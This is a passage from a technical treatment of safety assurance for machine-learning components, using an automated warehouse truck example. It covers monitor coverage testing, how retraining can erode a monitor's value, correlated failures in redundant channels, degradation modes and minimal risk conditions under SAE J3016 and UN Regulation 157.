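These numbers are minimums. If the monitor misses a single failure, the testers need 473 failures to show that it catches 99%. The failures also have to be independent, and 300 encounters with the same worker at the same rack may provide little more evidence than one.

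Testing the whole truck directly, without estimating coverage, would also take three million hours. The two figures match because, if dangerous failures occur at a rate λ, collecting 3/(1 − c) of them takes 3/(λ(1 − c)) hours, and λ(1 − c) is the target rate of uncaught failures. Improving the detector therefore doesn't shorten the test. If it missed a hundredth as many people, the monitor would need only 99% coverage and the testers only 299 failures, but those failures would occur a hundredth as often.

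Estimating coverage separately therefore saves time only if testers can produce failures faster than they occur in service. For example, if they know that the detector misses kneeling people, they can put a kneeling dummy in the aisle 300 times in a few days and measure how well the monitor catches that one kind of failure.

### Injecting faults

Hardware engineers often speed up such tests by causing faults on purpose. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) examined when coverage measured this way holds in service. They considered systems in which one component does the work and a checker looks for its errors, and illustrated them with a program that calculates sines.

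A simple checker for a program that computes sines can raise an alarm at any answer above 1, because no sine is greater than 1. It catches every mistake if the program's wrong answers are all above 1, such as 1.2, but none if they all stay within the valid range, such as 0.4 where the answer should be 0.8. The same checker's coverage, meaning the share of failures it catches, can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on the program it watches. Popov and Strigini conclude that nobody can define coverage without assuming a particular component, or a population of possible components, for the checker to watch.

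For some faults this causes little trouble. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, and testers can expose the computer to stronger radiation of the same kind, spread in the same way. This makes faults more frequent but gives no reason to expect a different mix, so the measured coverage should hold in service. One exception is radiation so strong that a second fault arrives before the system has handled the first. Testers can check for this by measuring how often faults occur and how long the system takes to respond.

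Design faults have no natural source whose intensity testers can increase, so testers have to invent faults and insert them into the program. Each altered version contains all the original faults plus an inserted one. Popov and Strigini point out that the probability of catching an inserted fault may be unrelated to the probability of catching any real fault. Even comparing two products this way can mislead, because the better one may do worse on the inserted faults.

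Likewise, if testers flip bits in the weights of the truck's detector, it may report people everywhere or nowhere, which a monitor can easily notice. The unaltered detector works well but misses people who kneel, a failure that is harder to notice. Fault injection is still useful for debugging, and an assessor can reasonably reject a monitor that misses crude faults. But catching 30,000 crude faults doesn't show that the monitor would catch 99.99% of subtle ones.

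### Corrupted images

Testers can also leave the detector unchanged and give it bad inputs. For their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues adapted FARM, a fault-injection method, by replacing the faults with noisy, altered or unfamiliar images. They counted an alarm as useful for the whole system if it cancelled a wrong answer, even one about an ordinary image.

The benchmark measures what coverage requires, and its rule against using the test images to build the monitor guards against an obvious bias. However, because the images arrived in random order, the benchmark can't assess a monitor that looks for objects vanishing between successive frames. If a monitor catches more errors in noise than in fog, or the reverse, its average score also depends on how much of each the testers chose to include.

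In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying networks with RoMA, a method that can estimate an error rate without observing any errors. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. It then fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and estimates the probability of an error from the distribution's tail.

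RoMA's estimates were off by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where researchers could calculate the exact probabilities. The truck needs much finer precision because its monitor may let through only 0.01% of failures. A wrong assumption about the shape of the curve matters most in the tail, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the values don't always follow a normal distribution. Their extension to whole categories of input makes altered copies only of inputs that the network classifies correctly, so it covers slightly degraded images of people the detector finds, but not images of people it misses from the start.

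### Simulated failures

Testers can run the whole machine, including the brakes, in a simulator. Ferreira and colleagues' survey cites a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on separate inputs had missed. This can happen when a small steering error changes the car's next inputs and so leads to a larger error. Testers can also run the same scenario with and without the monitor to see which accidents it prevents and which of its interventions are unnecessary.

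Simulators can produce failures quickly. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test a learned controller under conditions derived from the ways the manoeuvre can physically fail. The researchers judged whether the car completed the manoeuvre and whether it was still recoverable when the controller handed back control. Only 16.9% of 1,152 trials were acceptable, which leaves more than 950 failures to learn from. But test conditions that cover the possible failures don't show how often each occurs on a real road. A simulator also can't reveal a failure that depends on something its builders left out, such as how a real laser reflects off wet concrete.

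Even if the failures themselves are realistic, testers can combine them wrongly. Suppose 90% of the truck's encounters take place in bright aisles and 10% in dim ones:

| Aisles | Share of encounters | Detector's miss rate | Monitor's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 90% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Dim | 10% | 0.91% | 50% |

The overall miss rate is again 1 in 1,000. The monitor's coverage should be averaged over misses, 91% of which occur in dim aisles, so the true coverage is 0.09 × 99% + 0.91 × 50% = 54%. Averaging over encounters instead gives 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94%, but the truck would have about eight times as many uncaught failures as 94% coverage would leave.

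Popov and Strigini describe in general terms how this error depends on whether the monitor does well or badly in the situations that are hard for the component. Testers usually don't know which, so the simple average isn't a cautious estimate. Herd and colleagues likewise warn that a single failure probability is rarely adequate for a learned component, because its performance depends strongly on the situation. They suggest collecting failures in shadow mode. This gives the right mix of failures for the places where the trucks have driven, but the failures still occur only at their natural rate.

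### A safer controller in a less safe car

The mix of failures also changes whenever developers train the component further. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested how this affects coverage. A single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, drove a simulated car in CARLA. A separate monitor, with no machine learning, used lidar data that the network did not use. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast objects ahead were approaching, and braked if the car came too close to stop.

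The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5. They tested each version on 2,400 trips through a simulated town, one for each combination of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They used the same monitor in every test.

The computer first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, and recorded every action of the network. It then replayed the trip with the monitor. The researchers recorded all alarms but let the monitor brake only in the last 2 seconds before the crash, because a false alarm that slowed the car earlier might have kept it from meeting the same hazard. Two seconds was enough time to react and stop at the car's top speed of 50 km/h. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

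The comparison between C2 and C5 gives the most striking result. These were the two versions that crashed least often without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
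| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the extra training reduced crashes when the network drove alone but increased them when the monitor was on. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. The network had apparently learned to handle many of the situations the monitor could handle, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were of kinds the monitor couldn't prevent.

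An engineer who measured coverage on C2 and assumed it still applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that help separate these effects. Safety gain compares the system with and without its monitor, residual hazard compares the monitored system with one whose learned component is always right, and availability cost is the useful work lost to the monitor. In the lightest traffic, the monitor's safety gain fell from 0.38 crashes per kilometre with C2 to about 0.17 with C5. Assuming a perfect controller would never crash, the residual hazard was 0.120 with C2 and 0.125 with C5. A lower safety gain does no harm if it only means that the controller needs less help, so the integrity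 claim depends on the residual hazard.

### How far the result carries

Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each version made 600 trips at each level of traffic, with at most one crash per trip. With that many trips, a fall in coverage of 14 points or more is probably not due to chance, but the 4% increase in crashes in the lightest traffic could easily be. Crashes increased at all four levels of traffic, which is stronger evidence of a real effect, although the same 150 routes were used at each level.

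The car also drove very badly. Even C5 crashed about once every 2 to 3 kilometres without the monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. They trained the network only once, so the experiment can't show how often further training has this effect. Training didn't make the car steadily worse, either, because in the lightest traffic, with their monitors on, C1 crashed 0.23 times per kilometre, nearly twice as often as C5.

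The replays left out accidents that the monitor might cause, such as rear-end collisions when the car brakes for no reason. The false alarm rate for C5 was between 0.5% and 0.8% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that is a false alarm every 12 to 20 seconds on average, although the count includes warnings of real hazards that came more than 2 seconds before a crash. A controller could also learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake. Including such accidents could make the effect of training on the whole car better or worse.

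These limits matter less than they would for a study that claimed to measure a typical effect. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can occur, so a safety argument cannot assume it is absent. One clear example is enough to support that claim, and Popov and Strigini's theory had already predicted the effect. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared since, so it is unknown how common the effect is in mature systems.

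### Estimating again after an update

A similar thing could happen to the truck. Suppose its detector causes 100 dangerous failures in 10,000 hours, 90 with people standing and 10 with people kneeling, and that the monitor catches all of the first kind and none of the second. The developers then retrain the detector:

| Detector | Misses of standing people | Misses of kneeling people | Coverage | Uncaught failures |
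|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| First update | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Second update | 10 | 15 | 40% | 15 |

The first update lowers coverage to 50% without making the truck more dangerous. The second detector still misses only a quarter as many people as the original, but the truck now has 50% more uncaught failures. A developer who looked only at the detector's total number of misses would release the second detector.

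According to Popov and Strigini, an update is certain not to make the system worse only if the component still gets right everything it got right before. Developers can check this by running the old and new detectors on the same recorded encounters and examining every new miss. This takes little effort and would probably show that the second update breaks the condition. But a recording contains only some of the possible encounters, so finding no new misses doesn't prove that there are none.

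Terrosi and colleagues therefore call for a quantitative assessment of the component and monitor together at every change, and admit that this is much more work than assessing them separately. Herd and colleagues consider complete statistical evidence for a whole system infeasible, so they estimate each component by itself and leave combinations to future work. The two positions are easier to reconcile for a small system like the truck's, where the designer can treat the detector and its monitor as one component and count only the failures that get past both. This measures the right quantity, but showing that the truck meets its target again takes 3 million hours without a failure.

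A new estimate is more urgent if developers train the truck's controller with a penalty for each time the monitor intervenes, because this mainly removes failures that the monitor catches. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alarms in training would reduce its coverage further, but they didn't test it.

A designer could instead claim only the lowest coverage measured in any situation, which was 50% in the dim aisles. This claim still holds if failures shift from bright aisles to dim ones, but it may not hold if a new kind of failure appears in the dim aisles. Another argument replaces coverage with the probability that the monitor has any relevant fault, which requires a monitor simple enough that it might have none.

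Retraining causes the least trouble when the monitor catches every failure of a specified kind. Popov and Strigini distinguish complete checkers, whose specification covers all errors, from partial ones, whose specification leaves gaps. If a laser scanner stops the truck for every obstacle at leg height in a dry aisle, it doesn't matter there if retraining changes which people the camera misses. The designer still has to show that the scanner works and that the truck stays in dry aisles, but doesn't have to show this again each time the detector changes.

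## Redundant channels and how diverse they are

When no conventional sensor, backup or limit can control a hazard, several learned channels have to check one another. A channel is a complete path from sensing to decision. Having two or more helps less the more often they fail in the same encounter.

### How channels vote

Engineers name a voting arrangement after the number of channels that must call for action. With one-out-of-two voting, written 1oo2, the truck brakes if either of two detectors reports a person. With 2oo2 voting both must report one, and with 2oo3 voting any two of three. Suppose each detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and also reports a person in 1 clear aisle out of 100. If the detectors fail independently, the results are:

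| Arrangement | People missed | Needless stops in clear aisles |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1oo2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 2oo2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2oo3 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

1oo2 voting tolerates a miss by either channel but doubles the false alarms. 2oo2 voting tolerates a false alarm from either channel but doubles the misses, so it is a poor choice when the safe state is standing still. 2oo3 voting tolerates one miss or one false alarm and can keep a machine running after a channel fails, but it needs a third channel.

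Names for redundant architectures can be misleading. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki use "2-of-2" for a pair of channels that must agree for the system to run. Either channel can stop the system, so the pair is 1oo2 in the notation of IEC 61508. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a voter that outputs the answer of two networks if they agree and "undecided" if they don't. Whether this is safe depends on how the system responds to "undecided".

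An ensemble of networks often averages scores instead of counting votes, which can let one badly wrong channel outweigh two correct ones. Suppose a person is in a truck's path, three detectors put the probability of a person at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, and the truck brakes at 0.5 or more. With 2oo3 voting, the truck would brake because two detectors reach the threshold. With averaging, the score is 0.42 and the truck drives on.

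No arrangement of redundant channels can correct a mistake that every channel makes. Comparing two copies of the same network reveals only random hardware errors, such as a flipped bit. Comparison can catch errors from training only if the channels differ.

### Eight ways to differ

The draft of TR 5469 that Egawa and Mariani presented names eight kinds of diversity. The examples are for the truck.

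| What differs | Example | Shared mistake it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Two suppliers build the detectors | One team's misreading of the requirement |
| Labelling rules | Only one set of rules requires a label for a lone arm or leg | Neither detector learns to find half-hidden people |
| Problem formulation | One network finds people, the other finds free floor | Missing anyone who doesn't look like a typical person |
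| Training data | Images from different warehouses | A posture or garment absent from one collection |
| Hardware | Two types of processor | A design fault in one type |
| Sensing | Camera and lidar | Missing people in the dark |
| Self-checks or validation | Different plausibility tests | A gap in one test |
| AI technology | A neural network and another type of model | A weakness typical of neural networks |

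Two detectors can differ in all eight ways and still both miss a man hidden up to the neck behind a stack of boxes. Cases like this, which are hard for any detector, are the main reason detectors do not fail independently.

### Why hard cases defeat independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect for conventional programs. They imagined a population of programmers who could all write a program to the same specification. They measured the difficulty of each input x by θ(x), the share of these programs that fail on it.

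Now pick two programs at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system meets in service gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the mean difficulty, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The actual probability is higher by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Choosing the programmers independently therefore doesn't make their programs fail independently.

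Suppose two detectors for the truck each miss 1 person in 1,000. Independence predicts 1 joint miss in a million encounters. But if all the misses fall in the hardest 1% of encounters, where each detector misses 10% of people, the joint rate is:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The probability that both detectors fail is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 predicted by assuming independence. The squared mean failure probability contributes 0.000001 to this figure, and the variance contributes 0.000099. Adding the second detector therefore reduces the probability of failure only tenfold, instead of the thousandfold expected if the detectors failed independently.

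Each additional detector cuts the miss rate by another factor of ten. The truck's target allows 1 miss in 10 million encounters, so five detectors under 1oo5 voting would just meet it, whereas three would be enough if they were independent.

Majority voting can even make detection worse. If a typical detector misses 80% of kneeling people, 2oo3 voting among three such detectors misses 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90% of them.

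Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs the population could produce, and a particular pair may do better or worse. They also count a disagreement between programs as a failure, cautiously assuming that nothing else could take over. The truck can stop when its detectors disagree, so under 1oo2 voting only misses by both detectors count as failures.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

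Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

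Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 such tests would be expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

In Knight and Leveson's counts, the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. A randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13, compared with 0.4 if failures were independent. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 50, which is useful but far less than the 1,900 expected under independence.

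Some pairs did much worse than average. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 tests, and program 20, written in California, also failed every one of those. Combining them would have gained nothing over using program 8 alone.

The shared faults mostly came from misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

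The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a failure whenever any of 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail together with different answers, and comparing those answers would reveal the failure. Comparison doesn't help in the truck, because two detectors that both miss a person give the same answer.

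Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original claim was only that a multi-version system may be less reliable than predicted by assuming its versions fail independently, and such a system can still be useful.

Cost used to limit N-version programming, because writing five versions takes about five times the work. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports that people have started to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. However, versions from one language model may share more misconceptions than versions written by 27 students, which could make them less useful.

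### Do neural networks err together?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how strongly the errors of two small image classifiers correlate. A correlation of 0 corresponds to independence, and 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same images. If both have the same small failure probability p and the correlation is ρ, then:

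P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on small photographs. Changing the architecture or the random starting weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

However, the networks trained on separate images were also less accurate. Under the exact version of the formula, joint failures stayed at about 6.5% for letters and rose from about 22% to 26% for photographs. Since the lower correlation did not reduce joint failures, a designer should compare joint failures directly. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to make different errors. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks again became less accurate.

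With a correlation of 0.6, the truck's two detectors would both miss about 6 people in 10,000, so the second detector would catch only four of every ten people the first one missed. The example above, in which both detectors miss 1 person in 10,000, corresponds to a correlation of just 0.1. But the classifiers in the experiment were wrong on 9% to 34% of images, and nobody knows whether detectors that miss 1 person in 1,000 have similar correlations.

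Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by the two networks' combined confidence. Where the networks were most confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly. In the least confident eighth of the images, the correlation between their errors fell to between 0.23 and 0.45. Some of the confident joint errors may come from wrongly labelled images, but comparing the two networks would not reveal any of these errors.

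*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) is a newer study of object detection, which is closer to the truck's task. Nagao and Machida ran several detectors on images from a driving simulator and calculated the share of detections that at least one detector got right. The remainder, shown below, is the share that every detector got wrong, which no voting scheme can correct.

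| Arrangement | Errors common to all channels |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, one camera | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n on two cameras, 30 cm apart | 15.5% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, one camera | 15.6% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS, one camera | 7.8% |
| FCOS and SSD, one camera | 7.1% |
| YOLOv8n on five cameras | 9.7% |
| Five different models, one camera | 4.4% |

YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n belong to the same family of detectors, while FCOS and SSD have different designs. If the detectors failed independently, each pair would have a shared error rate of 3% to 4%. The actual rate is about four times that for the two YOLO detectors and about twice that for FCOS and SSD. Adding a second camera beside the first helped no more than adding a second detector from the same family.

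Unlike the classifiers, these detectors therefore benefited from different architectures. The two results may be compatible, because Gottschalk and colleagues varied the architecture only by adding a layer. The errors that Nagao and Machida counted include false detections as well as misses, so the table doesn't give the joint miss rate that the truck's designer needs. The images also come from a single simulated town.

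Nagao and Machida also compared voting rules, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false detections. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.522. Five different models scored 0.563 when a detection by any one of them counted, and 0.410 when all five had to agree. With five cameras, every rule scored below 0.4. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which compares every camera's results with the view from the centre.

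### What a different sensor adds

Two models that look at the same dark image both lack the information they need. A lidar supplies its own light, so the encounters that are hard for it are partly different ones. If each channel has its own difficulty, θ₁ for the camera and θ₂ for the lidar, Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance between the two channels' miss rates can be zero or even negative. Suppose the camera channel misses 10% of people in the dimmest 1% of encounters, the lidar channel misses 10% in the dustiest 1%, and each misses nobody otherwise. If dim and dusty encounters never coincide, the two channels never miss the same person. If half of the dusty encounters are also dim, both channels miss the same person in 1 of 20,000 encounters, and if all of them are, in 1 of 10,000. The warehouse owner can reduce the overlap by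 improving the lighting in dusty aisles.

There is little evidence from learned systems. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks up to five views of three-dimensional digits. This lowered the correlation more than their other methods did, but not enough to get the benefits of independence. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracker in which a camera made up for a radar that often failed to separate neighbouring objects. The combination missed only about 0.25% to 0.30% of objects, but its false positive rate was above 4%. False positives usually increase when either channel can report an object, and in one sequence a spurious radar echo led the tracker to report a person who was not there.

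Different sensors can still fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats independence as a reasonable assumption in cases such as sunlight blinding a camera while a radar keeps measuring. But it warns that software can delay or freeze sensor data before the system combines it, and that weather can interact with wear or misalignment. On the truck, a knock to a shared mounting bracket could turn both sensors away from the aisle, and one faulty clock could give both channels old data.

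### Several encoders in one transformer

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building redundancy into a single neural network. Each type of sensor would have its own encoder, which turns raw input into an internal representation. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, would combine these representations. If one sensor fails, the others are meant to keep supplying useful information.

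Kirchner and colleagues compare this with decomposition in ISO 26262, where two independent parts can share a safety requirement and each meet a lower integrity level. They argue that using separate encoders is analogous to the standard's requirement that redundant parts have no common cause of failure, and that the fusion inside the network acts as a kind of voter.

The comparison fails after the encoders because everything passes through the shared transformer. A training error there affects the result no matter how many sensors work. If the transformer alone caused the truck to miss 1 person in 10,000, the miss rate would be at least that high even with perfect encoders, and that is 1,000 times the truck's target. Unlike a conventional voter, which is simple enough to verify, the transformer consists of learned weights.

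In the outlined implementation, the camera and lidar share even more processing. Software projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps and merges the two, and a single vision transformer processes the result. A wrong calibration between lidar and camera would corrupt the merged image before any encoder received it. The separate encoder handles text, such as the driver's requests, so it can't provide a second way to detect pedestrians.

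Fusion may still improve detection, because a faint trace in the camera image and a few lidar points can together reveal a person whom neither would reveal alone. It could also help the system cope with a failed sensor. But Kirchner and colleagues present no experiment and leave verifying the independence to future work. A designer should therefore treat the whole network as one channel. Gottschalk and colleagues note that testers can only test such fused designs as a whole.

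### Testing two subsystems separately

Mobileye, the company behind the RSS rules, takes the opposite approach. It has promoted a self-driving system with two perception subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, each meant to support driving by itself. It argues that this makes validation much easier, because developers can test each subsystem separately to a far lower standard than the whole system has to meet.

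If the subsystems are independent, they need far less testing. To meet the truck's target, two independent channels under 1oo2 voting would each have to miss fewer than about 1 person in 3,200. Testers could show this with about 12,000 encounters per channel without a miss, instead of 30 million for the whole truck. For cars, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly demonstrating sufficiently safe perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, and that two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million.

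A correlation of 0.01 raises the 52 million to 37 billion. Someone must therefore show that the correlation is far smaller, which Gottschalk and colleagues calculate takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly found that experiments on conventional programs cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

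Mobileye's two subsystems are more independent than separate encoders in one network, because they share no sensors and neither receives the other's data. But heavy rain can impair both, and so can errors in any map, clock or labelling rule they share. An assessor should ask how often, and in which conditions, the two have failed together before accepting a combined failure rate calculated by multiplying their individual rates.

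Recorded disagreements can't answer that question alone. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies where camera and lidar detectors disagree, object by object, which helps developers find the weaknesses of each. But when both detectors miss a person, there is no disagreement to record. Suppose the truck's two detectors have a million encounters with people and both miss 100 of them, as in the earlier example. The log contains 900 people whom only the first detector found, 900 whom only the second found and 998,100 whom both found. If we assume the detectors fail independently, these numbers give an estimate of 900 × 900 / 998,100, or about 1 joint miss instead of 100.

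The truck's testers therefore need another way to know who was there, such as tags on the workers' vests. They can also stage encounters in conditions that are hard for both detectors. If all joint misses fall in the hardest 1% of encounters, 300,000 staged encounters without a joint miss would provide as much evidence as 30 million ordinary ones. But this assumes that the testers know which encounters are the hardest. A second channel so simple that it may contain no relevant fault would be easier to defend.

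## Degrading in steps and reaching a minimal risk condition

When two channels disagree or a monitor trips, the machine has to operate with whatever still works. For the truck, that usually means braking. Other machines are better off continuing for a while at a lower speed, and a few have to continue because they have nowhere to stop.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

A fail-safe function goes to its safe state when a part fails. The truck's brakes are fail-safe if springs apply them and an electric current holds them off, because a broken wire then stops the truck. A fail-degraded function continues with reduced performance, as when the truck halves its speed because dust has shortened its scanner's range. A fail-operational function keeps working, as an aircraft's backup controller must.

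The labels describe functions, so one machine can need several of them. An automated car on a motorway may respond to a sensor fault by switching to a degraded mode, in which it stops overtaking and heads for the hard shoulder. Its steering and brakes have to be fail-operational until it gets there.

Fail-safe design mainly needs a way to detect faults. Fail-operational design also needs a second channel that can perform the function, and the designer then has to show that no single cause will disable both channels.

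### A ladder for the truck

A degradation ladder is an ordered list of modes, each requiring less of the machine than the one above it. The distances in this example come from the earlier formula for a person walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s, with a latency of 0.3 seconds.

| Mode | What triggers it | Top speed | What the truck must still detect | Time limit | Way back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
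| Normal | – | 2 m/s | Anything within 3.7 m | None | – |
| Slow | Scanner range falls below 4 m | 1 m/s | Anything within 1.9 m | None | Automatic, after 30 s with a range above 5 m |
| Creep | The scanner fails | 0.3 m/s | Contact with the front strip | 40 s, enough for 12 m | A technician repairs the scanner |
| Stop | Contact, a time limit or any other fault | 0 | Nothing | None | A worker inspects the truck |

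The truck enters slow mode when it loses an ability, whatever the cause. The designer therefore doesn't have to list everything that shortens the detection range, such as dust, fog or a dirty lens. The truck can measure its range by checking that it still detects reflectors at known places on the racks.

Slow mode starts at 4 metres, although the truck needs only 3.7, because the range may keep falling while the truck reacts. If the range falls by 1 metre a second, it shrinks by 30 centimetres before the brakes engage. After that, the distance the truck needs shrinks faster than the range does. If a thick cloud suddenly cuts the range to 2 metres, the truck has to brake to a stop rather than just slow down.

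No mode may depend on the part whose failure triggered it. Creep mode has to work after a scanner failure, so it uses the contact strip to detect legs. The learned controller can still steer, because the strip and the brakes limit the harm a steering mistake can do. The time limit is short because the truck's only remaining protection detects people by touching them. As in pallet pickup, the risk assessment has to accept light contact.

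The truck can safely return to a less restricted mode when the cause of the downgrade was outside the truck and has gone away. If the fault was inside the truck, good readings don't prove that it has been repaired, because a loose connector may work again for a minute and then fail at full speed. A learned monitor is allowed to move the truck to a more restricted mode but not back, just as the learned detector is allowed to add stops but not cancel the scanner's.

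### The seconds with one channel left

How long a mode may last depends partly on how likely the remaining channel is to fail. Suppose an automated car has two channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. When the main channel fails, the backup needs 10 seconds to stop the car. If the failures are independent, the rate at which the backup also fails within those 10 seconds is:

0.0001 × 0.0001 × 10/3600 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

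That is about 3 times in 100 billion hours. The opposite order, in which the backup fails first and the main channel has to stop the car, adds the same amount.

The calculation assumes that the car detects every failure immediately. If it tests the backup only at the start of an eight-hour day, a failed backup stays hidden for 4 hours on average, and the rate becomes 0.0001 × 0.0001 × 4 = 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is 1,440 times higher. A backup that does nothing in ordinary driving therefore needs a continuous self-test.

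Common causes matter even more. If 1% of a channel's failures also disable the other one, both fail together at a rate of:

0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is once in a million hours, which is 36,000 times the independent figure and uses up the whole SIL 2 allowance. Separate power supplies, cables and clocks might reduce it noticeably, but stopping in 5 seconds instead of 10 would not. For learned channels, even 1% would be optimistic because their errors correlate so strongly.

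### What "minimal risk condition" means

SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, calls the last step of degradation the minimal risk condition. According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the standard defines this as a condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring the vehicle, after performing the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. The fallback is the response to a failure or to leaving the operational design domain (ODD). At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to perform it, while at Level 4 the system performs it alone.

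The word "minimal" suggests a stricter requirement than the definition sets. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, the January 2020 definition was a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, it was a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, a much easier requirement to meet.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found a further ambiguity in the term "minimal risk condition". The attainable minimal risk condition is the best the vehicle can reach given all its limitations, including those of its driving system. The expected one is what the vehicle should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses in the driving system. J3016 defines the term in the attainable sense, but people often use it in the expected sense, as do parts of J3016.

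Suppose a car loses its only rear sensor on a motorway. It can't change lanes safely, so it stops in the middle lane even though the hard shoulder is empty. The car has reached its attainable condition but not the expected one. Under the attainable reading, a manufacturer could leave out the spare rear sensor and still claim that the car always reaches a minimal risk condition. An assessor should use the expected reading because it counts the missing sensor against the design.

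### Handing over under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies timings for the fallback. It covers automated lane keeping on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The version in force from January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during an emergency stop of this kind.

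When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which ends at a standstill. The table shows the fastest permitted sequence from 130 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², the highest deceleration the system should normally aim for.

| Time | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
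| 0 s | A visual signal, with a sound or vibration, asks the driver to take over | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest moment for the warning to escalate and include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s | Earliest moment for the manoeuvre to start | 361 m |
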